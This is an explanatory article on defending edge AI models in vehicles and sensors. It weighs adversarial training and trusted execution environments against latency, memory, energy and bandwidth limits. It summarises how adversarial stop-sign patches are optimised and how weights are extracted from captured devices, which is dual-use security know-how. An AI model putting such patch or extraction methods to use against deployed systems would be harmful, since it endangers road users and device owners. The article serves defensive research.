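# Adversarial training and trusted execution environments under the resource limits of vehicles and edge devices

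## Edge AI, its attackers and the two defences

Edge AI is the practice of running a trained neural network on the device that collects its data, such as a car, drone, security camera or glucose sensor, instead of sending the data to a distant data centre and waiting for the answer. An edge device is any computer that runs a model this way, from a vehicle's driving computer to the microcontroller inside a factory sensor. Attackers can alter the device's inputs so that the model makes mistakes, or they can get into the device and copy or change the model. The best-known defence against altered inputs is adversarial training. The best-known defence against copying and tampering is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the rest of the device cannot read or change. Researchers often dismiss both defences as too demanding for edge hardware.

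### Where the model learns and where it runs

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, splits a model's life into a training stage, in which an algorithm tunes the weights on example data, and a deployment stage, in which the finished model processes new inputs. Running the finished model on an input is called inference. For most edge products, a developer trains the model in a data centre, copies the same weights to every unit sold, and sends later versions over the air. The camera or car performs only inference, many times a second, for years.

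Some edge devices also train models. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for updating a model on the device itself. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes federated learning, in which many devices each compute a change to a shared model and a server merges the changes. In such systems, any extra computation for training uses the device's own processor and battery.

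The main reason to run inference on board is speed. Over a slow uplink, a cloud service often takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to answer, according to Pavel and colleagues, while vehicles that drive in convoy or exchange safety warnings need a response within 10 to 100 milliseconds. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gives privacy, lower bandwidth and the ability to work offline as further reasons. A drone that loses its radio link, for example, still has to steer. But attackers can get physical access to an edge device more easily than to a server in a locked building. The device may be on a lamp post or in the garage of a customer, who may be the attacker.

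### A stop sign with stickers on it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, though a person usually still reads it correctly. The standard example is a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real one. A sign classifier then reported a different sign, which the researchers had chosen beforehand, in every lab image and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving vehicle. These figures are attack success rates, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim.

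Stickers of this kind are adversarial patches, printed or projected patterns that make a camera model miss or misread an object. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the image that reaches the model as

X′ = M ⊙ A(P) + (1 − M) ⊙ X

Here X is the clean image, P is the patch, and A represents changes in the patch's size, angle and position in the camera's view. M is a mask with ones where the patch sits and zeros everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker changes only the area inside the mask but can print almost anything there. The attacker uses a computer to search for the P that most lowers the detector's confidence in the stop sign, with a penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce. To help the patch work outdoors, the search can average over many random sizes, positions, backgrounds and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation.

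The detector in a car has to find a sign in the street scene as well as name it, while a classifier only names it. NIST rates detectors as harder to fool because the attack must work on many candidate boxes at different scales. However, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a road test in which a printed adversarial stop sign fooled a car's detector. The test car, which had a front camera, approached the sign from 50 metres away, and the detector was fooled at 25 and at 20 metres.

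Commercial cars have been harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models, which they drove at walking pace past patched stop and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park. Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, two worked every time, both against the stop-sign recognition of one car model, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

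Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory helps them resist the patches. Three of the four models keep a sign in memory until they have driven past it, even if they detected it for only a second, so a patch has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the car that the patches worked on has it, and the one car without it resisted every attack the researchers tried.

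### What the attacker knows

Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they built their patches against two public detectors and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars. That makes them black-box attackers, who can only query a model or attack a substitute for it. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can directly compute which pixel changes do the most harm. Black-box attacks can be practical because adversarial examples often transfer between models for the same task. When the attacker can query the target, recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

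In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack to get round it. NIST insists on testing with adaptive attacks because many defences that withstood weak attacks later failed against better ones; it cites one team that got past 13 of them. Robust accuracy, a model's accuracy on inputs altered by an attack, therefore means little unless the attack is specified. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it can be reported without naming an attack.

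Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *No Privacy Left Outside* that a model on a phone or sensor is white-box to whoever holds the device, unless something hides the weights.

### What each defence promises

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. The trained model is meant to resist manipulation without other defences, so the device runs it as before. Wu and colleagues, who favour a different defence, acknowledge that the method adds no delay at inference. According to NIST, training against stronger attacks produces a more resilient model. NIST counts adversarial training among only three families of defence that have proved resilient, while far more have not.

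A TEE is meant to stop anyone outside it from reading the model or interfering with its calculations. The most common embedded version is Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure world and a normal world. With the model in the secure world, an intruder who controls the main operating system can still feed it images and read its answers but cannot copy or edit the weights. Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, describe this as a move from white-box towards black-box access. According to Zhang and colleagues, stealing a model takes a negligible number of queries in the white-box case and typically tens of thousands in the black-box case, where the copy is also less accurate.

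A TEE can also support attestation, a signed report that lets another party check what software a device holds. A manufacturer can then withhold the key to an encrypted model until the device proves it is in an approved state. These protections depend on the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must be correct for them to work.

The two defences protect against different threats. Even a perfectly isolated model can misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker reaches the model inside the TEE as part of an ordinary image. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, likewise note that an attacker who alters a traffic sign or forges a GPS signal misleads the car without breaking into any of its systems. Adversarial training does not make the weights file harder to copy or stop an intruder from replacing the robust model with another one.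 Eslami and Yu list tampered updates and manipulated weights among the dangers, and note that one malicious firmware update may reach an entire fleet.

The threats are still linked, because someone who extracts the weights from one captured device can refine a patch against the copy and then use it on every other device that runs the same or a similar model. Oesch and colleagues treat this as a central danger of edge deployment. A TEE that keeps the weights secret therefore makes an effective patch harder to design, although it does not improve the model's recognition of patched signs.

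### Four attackers

Oesch and colleagues want designers to specify the type of attacker instead of asking whether a device is secure in general. They define four attacker profiles, listed roughly in order of the access each one needs. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input access | Choose what the sensors receive and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | Someone who puts a patch on a stop sign and watches how cars react |
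| Software control | Control an application, driver or operating system outside the protected area | An intruder who has taken over a camera through the network |
| Device capture | Hold the device, read its storage, use debug ports, measure its power draw or radio emissions, attempt limited fault injection | A thief with a stolen drone |
| Laboratory access | Do all of that, and also open the chip's package and probe the circuits | A well-funded competitor or a state |

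The attacker profiles do not form a strict hierarchy. An attacker who holds a device does not necessarily control its TEE, and some physical faults can be induced without touching the hardware. The CLKSCREW attack induced faults and broke TrustZone using only the processor's own power-management controls. Oesch and colleagues also ask that any security claim state the attacker's budget, including the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment available, and the number of captured devices. They treat the theft of a manufacturer's software-signing keys and the compromise of its suppliers as separate cases.

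In their table of defences, TEE isolation protects against software control and some forms of device capture. Resisting an attacker with a laboratory requires a physical barrier, which must be justified separately. The table includes no training methods, although robustness to adversarial inputs is on their list of goals. Adversarial training is a defence against attackers with input access. It also keeps some value against the stronger attacker profiles, since a thief who has extracted a robust model still has to find a patch that fools it.

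### The two arguments

The argument that these defences are impractical appears mostly in the opening pages of papers that propose something else. Wu and colleagues propose a detector that changes at random from frame to frame. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that cleans the camera image before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues split the model between the TEE and the ordinary processor in a new way, while Wilson and colleagues describe the obstacles to running a whole model in a TEE because they aim to overcome them. Few of these papers set out the reasoning in full, but a reader can piece it together from them.

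Against adversarial training it goes like this:

1. **Robustness requires training against every plausible attack.** Wu and colleagues write that the method can overfit to the attacks in its training data and generalises poorly to new ones. Anticipating all of them, they add, "is not practical".
2. **Each attack multiplies the cost.** NIST calls adversarial training expensive because the developer has to generate adversarial examples over and over as training proceeds. A developer who wants cover against stickers, projections and faint pixel noise must pay for each.
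3. **The cost falls under the device's limits.** Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that adversarial training and similar defences impose heavy computing costs that are "impractical in such environments", by which they mean devices short of computing power. Sen and Dasgupta write that robust methods frequently increase the complexity of training, the size of the model or the delay at inference, and that this makes them hard to deploy on constrained hardware.

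If all three premises hold, a vehicle or sensor cannot have full adversarial training, and its designer has to settle for something cheaper.

Against the TEE:

1. **Protecting a model means running all of it inside.** The obvious economy is partial shielding, which runs only part of the model in the TEE. Wilson and colleagues object that leaving the TEE at any stage of inference gives the attacker extra material to exploit, such as whole layers of the network. Zhang and colleagues attacked several partly shielded models with the help of public models and data, and did nearly as well as against models with no shield.
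2. **Embedded TEEs lack the memory and the accelerators.** Their secure memory is usually small, so a large model may not fit. The graphics processor (GPU), which does the heavy arithmetic on a vehicle computer, normally lies outside the protected area. Wilson and colleagues keep the whole calculation on the slower main processor because the GPU could expose the weights and the intermediate results.
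3. **Deadlines rule out the delay.** Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown from shielding a whole model at about 50 times and call the approach "not practical".

Such delays can be expressed as multiples of λ, the time the undefended model needs for one image. Wu and colleagues ran a small object detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer for vehicles and robots, at 66.9 images a second, so λ was about 15 milliseconds. If a slowdown to 50λ carried over to that hardware, the detector would need three quarters of a second per image, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about ten metres in that time.

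## The limits on time, memory, energy and bandwidth

A slowdown to 50λ would be disastrous for the car in that example but harmless for a sensor that takes one reading an hour. The overhead a device can tolerate depends on its job and its hardware, which varies widely. For car chips alone, *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS).

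### Three classes of hardware

A vehicle's driving computer runs several models at once on images from many cameras. An embedded GPU board is a hand-sized computer that engineers build into drones, robots and roadside cameras. A microcontroller puts a slow processor and its memory on a single cheap chip, and some recent ones add a small accelerator for neural networks. The table gives the manufacturers' peak figures, from NVIDIA (2025) for the DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit, NVIDIA's specifications for the Jetson Orin boards, and STMicroelectronics' *The most powerful STM32 series ever made* for the STM32N6.

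| Class | Example | Peak computing | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving computer | DRIVE AGX Thor kit | 1,000 TOPS | 64 GB | 350 W |
| Embedded GPU board | Jetson Orin family | 34–275 TOPS | 4–64 GB | 7–75 W |
| Microcontroller | STM32N6 | 0.6 TOPS | 4.2 MB | about 0.2 W (accelerator only) |

The classes overlap at their boundaries. The newest Jetson boards, the Thor series, have up to 128 GB of memory and draw 40 to 130 W, according to NVIDIA. At the low end, the STM32N6 is large for a microcontroller. The chips in *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power μNPUs* (2025) have 128 KB to 2 MB of memory, and the slowest accelerator among them performs fewer than 5 billion operations a second.

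The DRIVE kit and the STM32N6 both deliver about 3 trillion operations per second per watt, although this comparison favors the STM32N6 because its figure covers only the accelerator. The DRIVE kit is faster mainly because a car can power and cool a 350 W computer. It has about 1,700 times the peak computing of the STM32N6 but 15,000 times the memory, so a designer who shrinks a model for a microcontroller usually runs out of memory first.

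A network needs memory for its weights and for its activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) identifies on-chip memory as the tightest limit on microcontrollers, because it has to hold the largest set of activations that exists at any one moment. Adding external memory helps little, since every access takes a lot of time and energy.

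YOLO-small, the detector that Wu and colleagues ran, has about 7.2 million weights. At one byte each, they take up 7.2 MB, more than the total memory of the STM32N6. One colour image at the detector's input size of 640 by 640 pixels needs another 1.2 MB, nearly ten times the memory of the smallest chips in the μNPU benchmark. Models for such chips have to be far smaller, and if a defence keeps a second model or a second copy of the image, that has to fit in the same memory.

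A driving computer has room for hundreds of such detectors, but its memory can still be too slow. The DRIVE kit's memory transfers 273 GB a second, so reading the weights of an 8-billion-parameter language model once, at one byte per weight, takes about 29 ms. Shojaei and colleagues include a model of that size in their benchmark as a typical dashboard assistant. The weights must be read again for nearly every word the model produces, so a detector on the same chip may have to wait.

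### Average speed and worst-case delay

Throughput is the number of images a system handles per second, and delay is the time between taking an image and having the answer. Improving one can make the other worse, as a drone experiment in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) shows. One copy of a position-estimating model on a Jetson Orin NX produced 4.7 estimates a second, each after 0.21 seconds. Four copies, taking turns with the incoming images, produced about 10 a second, but they slowed one another down, so each estimate took about 0.4 seconds.

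A system can meet its time limit on average and still miss it in some cases. Shojaei and colleagues timed an object detector, SSD, on 8-megapixel road images. It took 73 to 78 ms on average, within a limit of 100 ms, but its 99.9th percentile, the time that only one image in a thousand exceeds, was 102 to 107 ms. At ten images a second, such a system gives at least one late answer every 100 seconds. The researchers used a shared server, which probably made the slowest cases slower. They chose the 99.9th percentile as the benchmark's measure for all driving tasks because a car has to react in emergencies too.

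Timing a system for longer reveals slower worst cases. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) timed 100,000 consecutive runs of a small image classifier on several machines. On a Jetson Orin NX, the slowest run took between 1.1 and 4.4 times the median, depending on the power setting and the series of runs. They attribute the delays to the operating system, competing programs, heat and the way GPUs schedule work. Their solution runs the same classifier on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, where the slowest run took about 1.5 times the median.

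Que and colleagues also added a watchdog, a timer that sends the previous result, marked as old, whenever the new one is late. In 300,000 test frames, the system always delivered a new or old result at most 10.2 ms after the 100 ms deadline. But an old result cannot include a pedestrian who first appears in the late frame. The test also replaced the real perception model with a lighter one. The real model takes about 1.3 seconds per frame on that low-power board.

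Timing only the model leaves out the time it takes for an image to reach the model and for the model's answer to reach the rest of the car. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a driving model called DriveVA met a 1.2-second deadline on a parked car when the researchers timed only the model, but missed it on the road when they included the full path. Model time can therefore show that a system is too slow, but not that it is fast enough. The same caution applies to every overhead that researchers report in λ.

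### Converting λ into frames and metres

Wu and colleagues judge their detector against a perception deadline of 100 ms, which they take from a 2018 study by Lin and colleagues on the design of driving computers. Que and colleagues use the same figure. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) sets deadlines of 80 to 100 ms for whole chains of tasks, of which detection is only one.

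Driving tests in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) support a limit of about this size. The tests added delay to models that steer a car directly from camera images. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the models completed at least 91% of their routes. Problems began at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the models completed at most 8% of their routes and collided on at least 83%.

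With YOLO-small's λ of about 15 ms on the Jetson AGX Xavier, the whole defended system may take 100 / 15 ≈ 6.7λ. The detector itself uses 1λ of that, which leaves 5.7λ for the defence. For a system that takes k times λ, in a car moving at speed v:

delay = k × λ

distance travelled before the answer = v × k × λ

answers over a stretch of road of length D = D / (v × k × λ)

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres a second, a vehicle travels 17 centimetres during each λ. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the camera takes 30 images a second and that the detector can read the sign over the last 20 metres of the approach.

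| System time | Delay | Camera frames that pass | Metres travelled at 40 km/h | Answers in 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1λ | 15 ms | 0.4 | 0.17 | 120 |
| 2λ | 30 ms | 0.9 | 0.33 | 60 |
| 5λ | 75 ms | 2.2 | 0.83 | 24 |
| 6.7λ | 100 ms | 3 | 1.1 | 18 |
| 10λ | 150 ms | 4.5 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 50λ | 750 ms | 22 | 8.3 | 2 |

In the first two rows, this camera supplies at most 54 images over those 20 metres, so the detector is idle part of the time. Above about 2.2λ the detector starts to skip images, and at 6.7λ it processes one in three.

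The last column matters because a car should not brake for a single detection, which may be an error. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the car began to stop only after detecting the sign in three frames, two of them consecutive. At 50λ, it would reach the sign before meeting this condition.

The same simulations suggest that slow cars can tolerate delays of more than 100 ms. At 20 to 30 km/h, with a patch on the stop sign, cars with either of the team's two defences almost never missed the stop, even when perception ran only five times a second. At 40 km/h, one of the two defences began to fail when perception ran five to ten times a second. Delay probably matters less for spotting a stationary sign than for steering, where an outdated result leads directly to a wrong movement of the wheel.

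Other frame rates that Wu and colleagues report imply a λ of about 14 ms, which would raise the allowance from 6.7λ to 7λ. The slowest cases matter much more. If the detector's worst case were 4.4 times its median, as in the worst series on the Orin NX, and a defence stretched the delay in proportion, only 1.5λ would fit within 100 ms. With the ratio from the steadiest series, 6.1λ would fit.

Image size matters just as much. An 8-megapixel image has 20 times as many pixels as the 640 by 640 image that YOLO-small reads, and carmakers want the extra detail to detect small and distant objects. The SSD detector that took 73 to 78 ms on such images ran on an H100, a data-centre GPU. On that system, 100 ms is about 1.3λ on average but less than 1λ in the slowest cases, so in those cases the detector misses the deadline even without a defence.

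### Energy and heat

Energy is power multiplied by time, so a defence that keeps the same processor busy five times as long uses about five times the energy per image. How much that matters depends on what else drains the battery.

In an electric car, the motor uses most of the energy. *From Smarter to Hungrier* (Peltonen, 2026) measured the power drawn by a simple set of driver-assistance hardware in a laboratory. A Jetson AGX Orin, a lidar, a stereo camera and two thermal cameras drew a total of 108 W. The computer used 35 W of that while recording sensor data, without running any neural network. For commercial systems, Peltonen could find only estimates from companies and industry watchers, which were 70 to 150 W for Tesla's driver-assistance computers and 800 to 1,000 W for robotaxi features.

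Peltonen calculates that an extra 1,000 W raises an electric car's consumption by about 5%. This holds for a car that uses 20 kWh per 100 km and drives at 100 km/h, because the computer then runs for one hour and uses 1 kWh. At 25 km/h the same distance takes four hours, so the computer uses 4 kWh, which adds 20% if the rest of the consumption stays the same. The 350 W of the DRIVE kit would add just under 2% at the higher speed and 7% at the lower one. Computing therefore reduces range most in slow city traffic, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

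Devices without a motor spend a larger share of their energy on computation. Que and colleagues measured 7.4 W for the Orin NX while it ran a model. A camera with a 50 watt-hour battery could sustain that for less than seven hours. At the small end, MLCommons, the industry group that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, describes typical devices that need less than 50 mW for inference. Two AA batteries hold roughly 6 watt-hours and would last five days at a constant 50 mW, so designers let the chip sleep most of the time. If it works 1% of the time and uses almost nothing asleep, the batteries last about 500 days. A defence at 5λ cuts that to 100 days, so someone has to replace the batteries five times as often.

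Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and a processor that gets too hot slows down to prevent damage. Que and colleagues gave each machine a deadline 10% above its own median time. An overheated Orin missed 0.5% of its deadlines, compared with 0.011% for the FPGA. Engineers can also limit heat in advance by choosing a lower power setting, which makes λ longer. The AGX Xavier has settings of 10, 15 and 30 W. A λ measured on a well-cooled board in a laboratory may therefore be too short for the same board in a sealed housing on a lamp post.

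### Bandwidth

The size of an update that replaces a whole model is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. Adversarial training changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the robust version of a model takes no longer to send than the ordinary one.

At one byte per weight, YOLO-small is a 7.2 MB download, so sending it to a million cars takes 7.2 terabytes. Assuming mobile data costs one dollar per gigabyte, the manufacturer would pay $7,200. Sending UniAD, an 85-million-weight model in the MLPerf suite that covers everything from perception to planning, would cost $85,000, and sending the 8-billion-parameter dashboard assistant would cost $8 million. A carmaker could therefore replace a small detector every week if a new patch required it, though testing each version would cost far more than sending it.

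Getting the update to every device takes longer. A car may be parked in an underground garage for a month, and it runs the old model until it reconnects. Battery-powered sensors often have very slow radios. At an assumed 20 kilobits a second, even a 1 MB model takes almost seven minutes to download, and the radio draws power throughout.

A device could get around its own limits by sending its camera images to a server with a large, well-defended model, but this takes a lot of bandwidth. An 8-megapixel colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 6 gigabits a second. Even compressed a hundredfold, that is 27 GB an hour, as much data as 3,700 copies of YOLO-small. Compression also takes computing. The Orin Nano, the smallest Jetson Orin board, has no dedicated video encoder, so encoding a single high-definition stream occupies one or two of its six processor cores.

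The cloud's reply also comes too late. Pavel and colleagues report cloud delays of 200 to 300 ms for slow uplinks, which equal 13 to 20λ in the Xavier example, or 2.2 to 3.3 metres of travel at 40 km/h. An onboard detector with a 10λ defence would still respond sooner. On a crowded channel between cars and roadside equipment, the gap between safety messages may reach several seconds, according to Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*, proposes training models in the cloud but leaving each vehicle able to avoid collisions without a connection.

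### Which limits bind on which device

Whether a robustness method fits an edge device depends on the model and the hardware. A defence at 5λ fits a small detector on a Jetson whose delays are steady, but not an 8-megapixel detector on much faster hardware. A defence that needs 5 MB of extra memory is trivial for a car but impossible on an STM32N6. Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) are therefore too broad when they write, in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, an overview of an EU-funded project, that robustness methods add computation "incompatible with edge limits".

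On a driving computer, worst-case delay is usually the tightest limit and heat the second tightest, while memory capacity and update size seldom matter for a detector. Drones and battery-powered cameras must trade delay against energy, because a higher power setting shortens the delay but drains the battery sooner. On a microcontroller, memory limits which models and defences can run, and energy limits how often they can run. Deadlines on microcontrollers are often loose. For example, a factory sensor that monitors a bearing for wear can take a full second to produce each result.

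Manufacturers settle most of these limits when they choose the chip. Shojaei and colleagues see strong signs that carmakers and their suppliers already use MLPerf Automotive results when they ask for quotations. All five of the benchmark's tasks measure how fast ordinary models run without a defence, so a chip that only just meets a carmaker's target on them has no spare capacity to run one.

Spare capacity costs money on every unit. The two versions of the Jetson Thor board went on sale at $2,999 and $1,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. At those prices, choosing the faster version for 100,000 robots would cost $100 million more, and the buyer would have to justify the expense as protection against attacks that don't exist yet.

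Cars also stay in use long after their computers are outdated. NVIDIA's driving computers went from 60 TOPS with Xavier in 2018 to 1,000 TOPS with Thor in 2024, while Shojaei and colleagues cite figures of 9 to 23 years for the life of a passenger car. A car with a 2018 computer may still be on the road in 2040. Unless someone replaces the computer, any on-board defence against that year's adversarial patches will have to run in the time and memory the old chip has to spare.

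## What adversarial training costs, and who pays

Adversarial training needs none of that spare time and memory as long as the robust model is the same size as the one it replaces, because the extra computation happens earlier, during training. Whether edge limits rule the method out therefore depends on how much extra computation it needs and which computer does it.

### An attack inside every training step

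Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's answers are on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a contest over that number:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from an allowed set S, to make the loss on the image as large as possible. The developer chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Researchers usually limit the change in each colour value to ε, often 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This allows faint noise over the whole image but excludes a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot.

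Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for each batch of images:

1. Start from a random δ in which no value exceeds ε.
2. Run the altered images forward through the network to get the loss, then work backward from the loss to find out how each pixel affects it. This is one forward and one backward pass.
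3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L).
4. Clip any value of δ that has gone beyond ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Run one more forward and backward pass on the finished adversarial examples, this time to adjust the weights so that the loss falls.

A short attack is enough because longer searches find little more. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same.

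Each of the K attack steps takes one forward and one backward pass, as does the weight update, so a training step takes about K + 1 times as much computation as an ordinary one. CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so ordinary training needs 50,000 forward-backward passes per epoch (one pass through the data). Adversarial training needs 400,000 with K = 7 and 550,000 with K = 10. At those settings, a detector that ordinarily costs $10,000 to train would cost $80,000 or $110,000.

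Measured times are a little lower than expected. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with a 7-step attack, a ratio of 6.9 rather than the expected 8. On CIFAR-100, the ratio was 6.4 for seven steps and 2.5 for two. The ratios are probably lower because an attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so software can skip part of the backward pass.

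The extra computation makes the model much more robust, but far from completely so. In the same comparison, adversarial training raised accuracy against a 20-step attack from zero to 45.8% and lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 95.0% to 87.3%.

### Why robust models want more capacity and data

An ordinary classifier has to separate points, one for each image. A robust classifier has to keep its boundary out of a box of side 2ε around each point, so the boundary needs more bends and the network needs more weights to represent them. Mądry and colleagues tested this by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. Networks that were too small gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, even though they could learn the task with ordinary training.

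Robust models also need more data, because a large network can memorise the right answers for slightly altered versions of its training images and still misclassify altered versions of new images. In 2024, a scaling-law study by Bartoldson and colleagues and the paper *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* both tackled the two problems by enlarging models, data sets and computing budgets together.

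More recent measurements show that robustness grows slowly with model size. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) took vision transformers, a type of image model, that others had already trained on a large photo collection, and trained them further on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. The largest model had about 40 times as many trained weights as the smallest (292 million versus 7.4 million), but its robust accuracy was only nine points higher (62% versus 53%). Clean accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, and the memory needed for training rose from 1 to 11 GB.

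*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula to many image models:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of weights)

Each tenfold increase in size lowers the attack success rate by 13 points. The rate would be 49% for a model with 7.2 million weights, the size of YOLO-small, and 36% for one with 72 million. The formula averages over random noise, masks, pasted objects and image corruptions, none of them optimised against the model. It is therefore weak evidence about determined attackers, who probably succeed more often at every size.

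*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers built from language models of several sizes against a strong text attack until the attack's success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there. The larger models needed less computation for this defence relative to their original training. No model reached the target when trained with a weaker attack. If the pattern with size also holds for images, the small models that suit edge devices need the most defence computation relative to their original training, though the absolute amount is small.

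### Cheaper attacks for training

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the K + 1 factor with "free" training. The backward pass used to update the weights already computes gradients almost all the way back to the input, so extending it to the pixels adds almost no computation. One pass can then update both the weights and δ. Because each pass provides only one attack step, the method trains on each batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes constant.

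With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes on CIFAR-10, five minutes more than ordinary training, and its robust accuracy of 46.8% slightly exceeded that of the 7-step method. Raising m from 2 to 8 increased robust accuracy from 33.9% to 46.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 86.0%. Researchers still use free training; for example, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used it to produce the robust models for its experiments.

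In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revisited the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that others had dismissed as too weak. FGSM takes a single step of full size, δ = ε · sign(∇L). Wong and colleagues first add random noise to the clean image, then take one step of 1.25ε and clip the result. An epoch takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones, one for the attack and one for updating the weights.

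The methods were compared on one graphics card with the same network and the same general speed-ups, such as lower numerical precision. The test attack had 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Single step of 1.25ε, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
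| Single step of ε, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Single step of 2ε, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |

The multi-step method still gives the most robust model, by more than four points, but takes nearly six times as long to train as the good single-step version. If 45% robust accuracy is enough, the difference in training time is smaller, since single-step training reached that level in 6.3 minutes and 7-step PGD in 17.5.

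The original 7-step code took 4,966 minutes on the same card. Switching to a single-step attack speeds up training by a factor of less than three, so most of the well-known long training time on CIFAR-10 came from a larger network, 205 epochs instead of 10, and slow arithmetic.

On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, single-step training took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards and reached 43% robust accuracy. Free training took 52 hours to reach the same robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. Both runs used an ε of 2 steps, a quarter of the CIFAR-10 limit. At an assumed $1 per card per hour, the single-step run cost about $50.

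### Catastrophic overfitting

The last two rows of the table show catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong and colleagues coined. Partway through training, a model loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, although it still withstands the single-step attack it trains on. The training loss looks normal, and clean accuracy may improve.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked a collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while robust accuracy against a 10-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, as many training programs do, and the averaged model's robust accuracy stayed at 44 to 46% throughout.

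Pan found that along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% while robustness fell by about 70%. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is nearly flat in this direction, so it does little to move the weights back. The remedy is to test the model after each epoch with a multi-step attack and, if robustness has dropped sharply, replace the weights with their running average.

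Other papers explain the collapse differently. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute it to the fixed size of the training attack. One of their collapsed models withstood a single-step attack of size 6/255 but not a smaller one of 2/255, because the loss surface had become wavy and the model was robust only to certain attack sizes. SORA therefore draws a random step size for every pixel and lowers the upper limit when the loss surface starts to bend. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to react to a trigger pattern. These explanations are compatible, since Pan describes where the weights end up and the other two describe what the model has learned by then.

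Collapse also has some early warning signs. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient used to build the adversarial example with the gradient from the weight update, both of which training already computes. The two began to diverge about 50 batches before robustness visibly fell. Pan found that a similar signal decayed over 200 to 300 batches.

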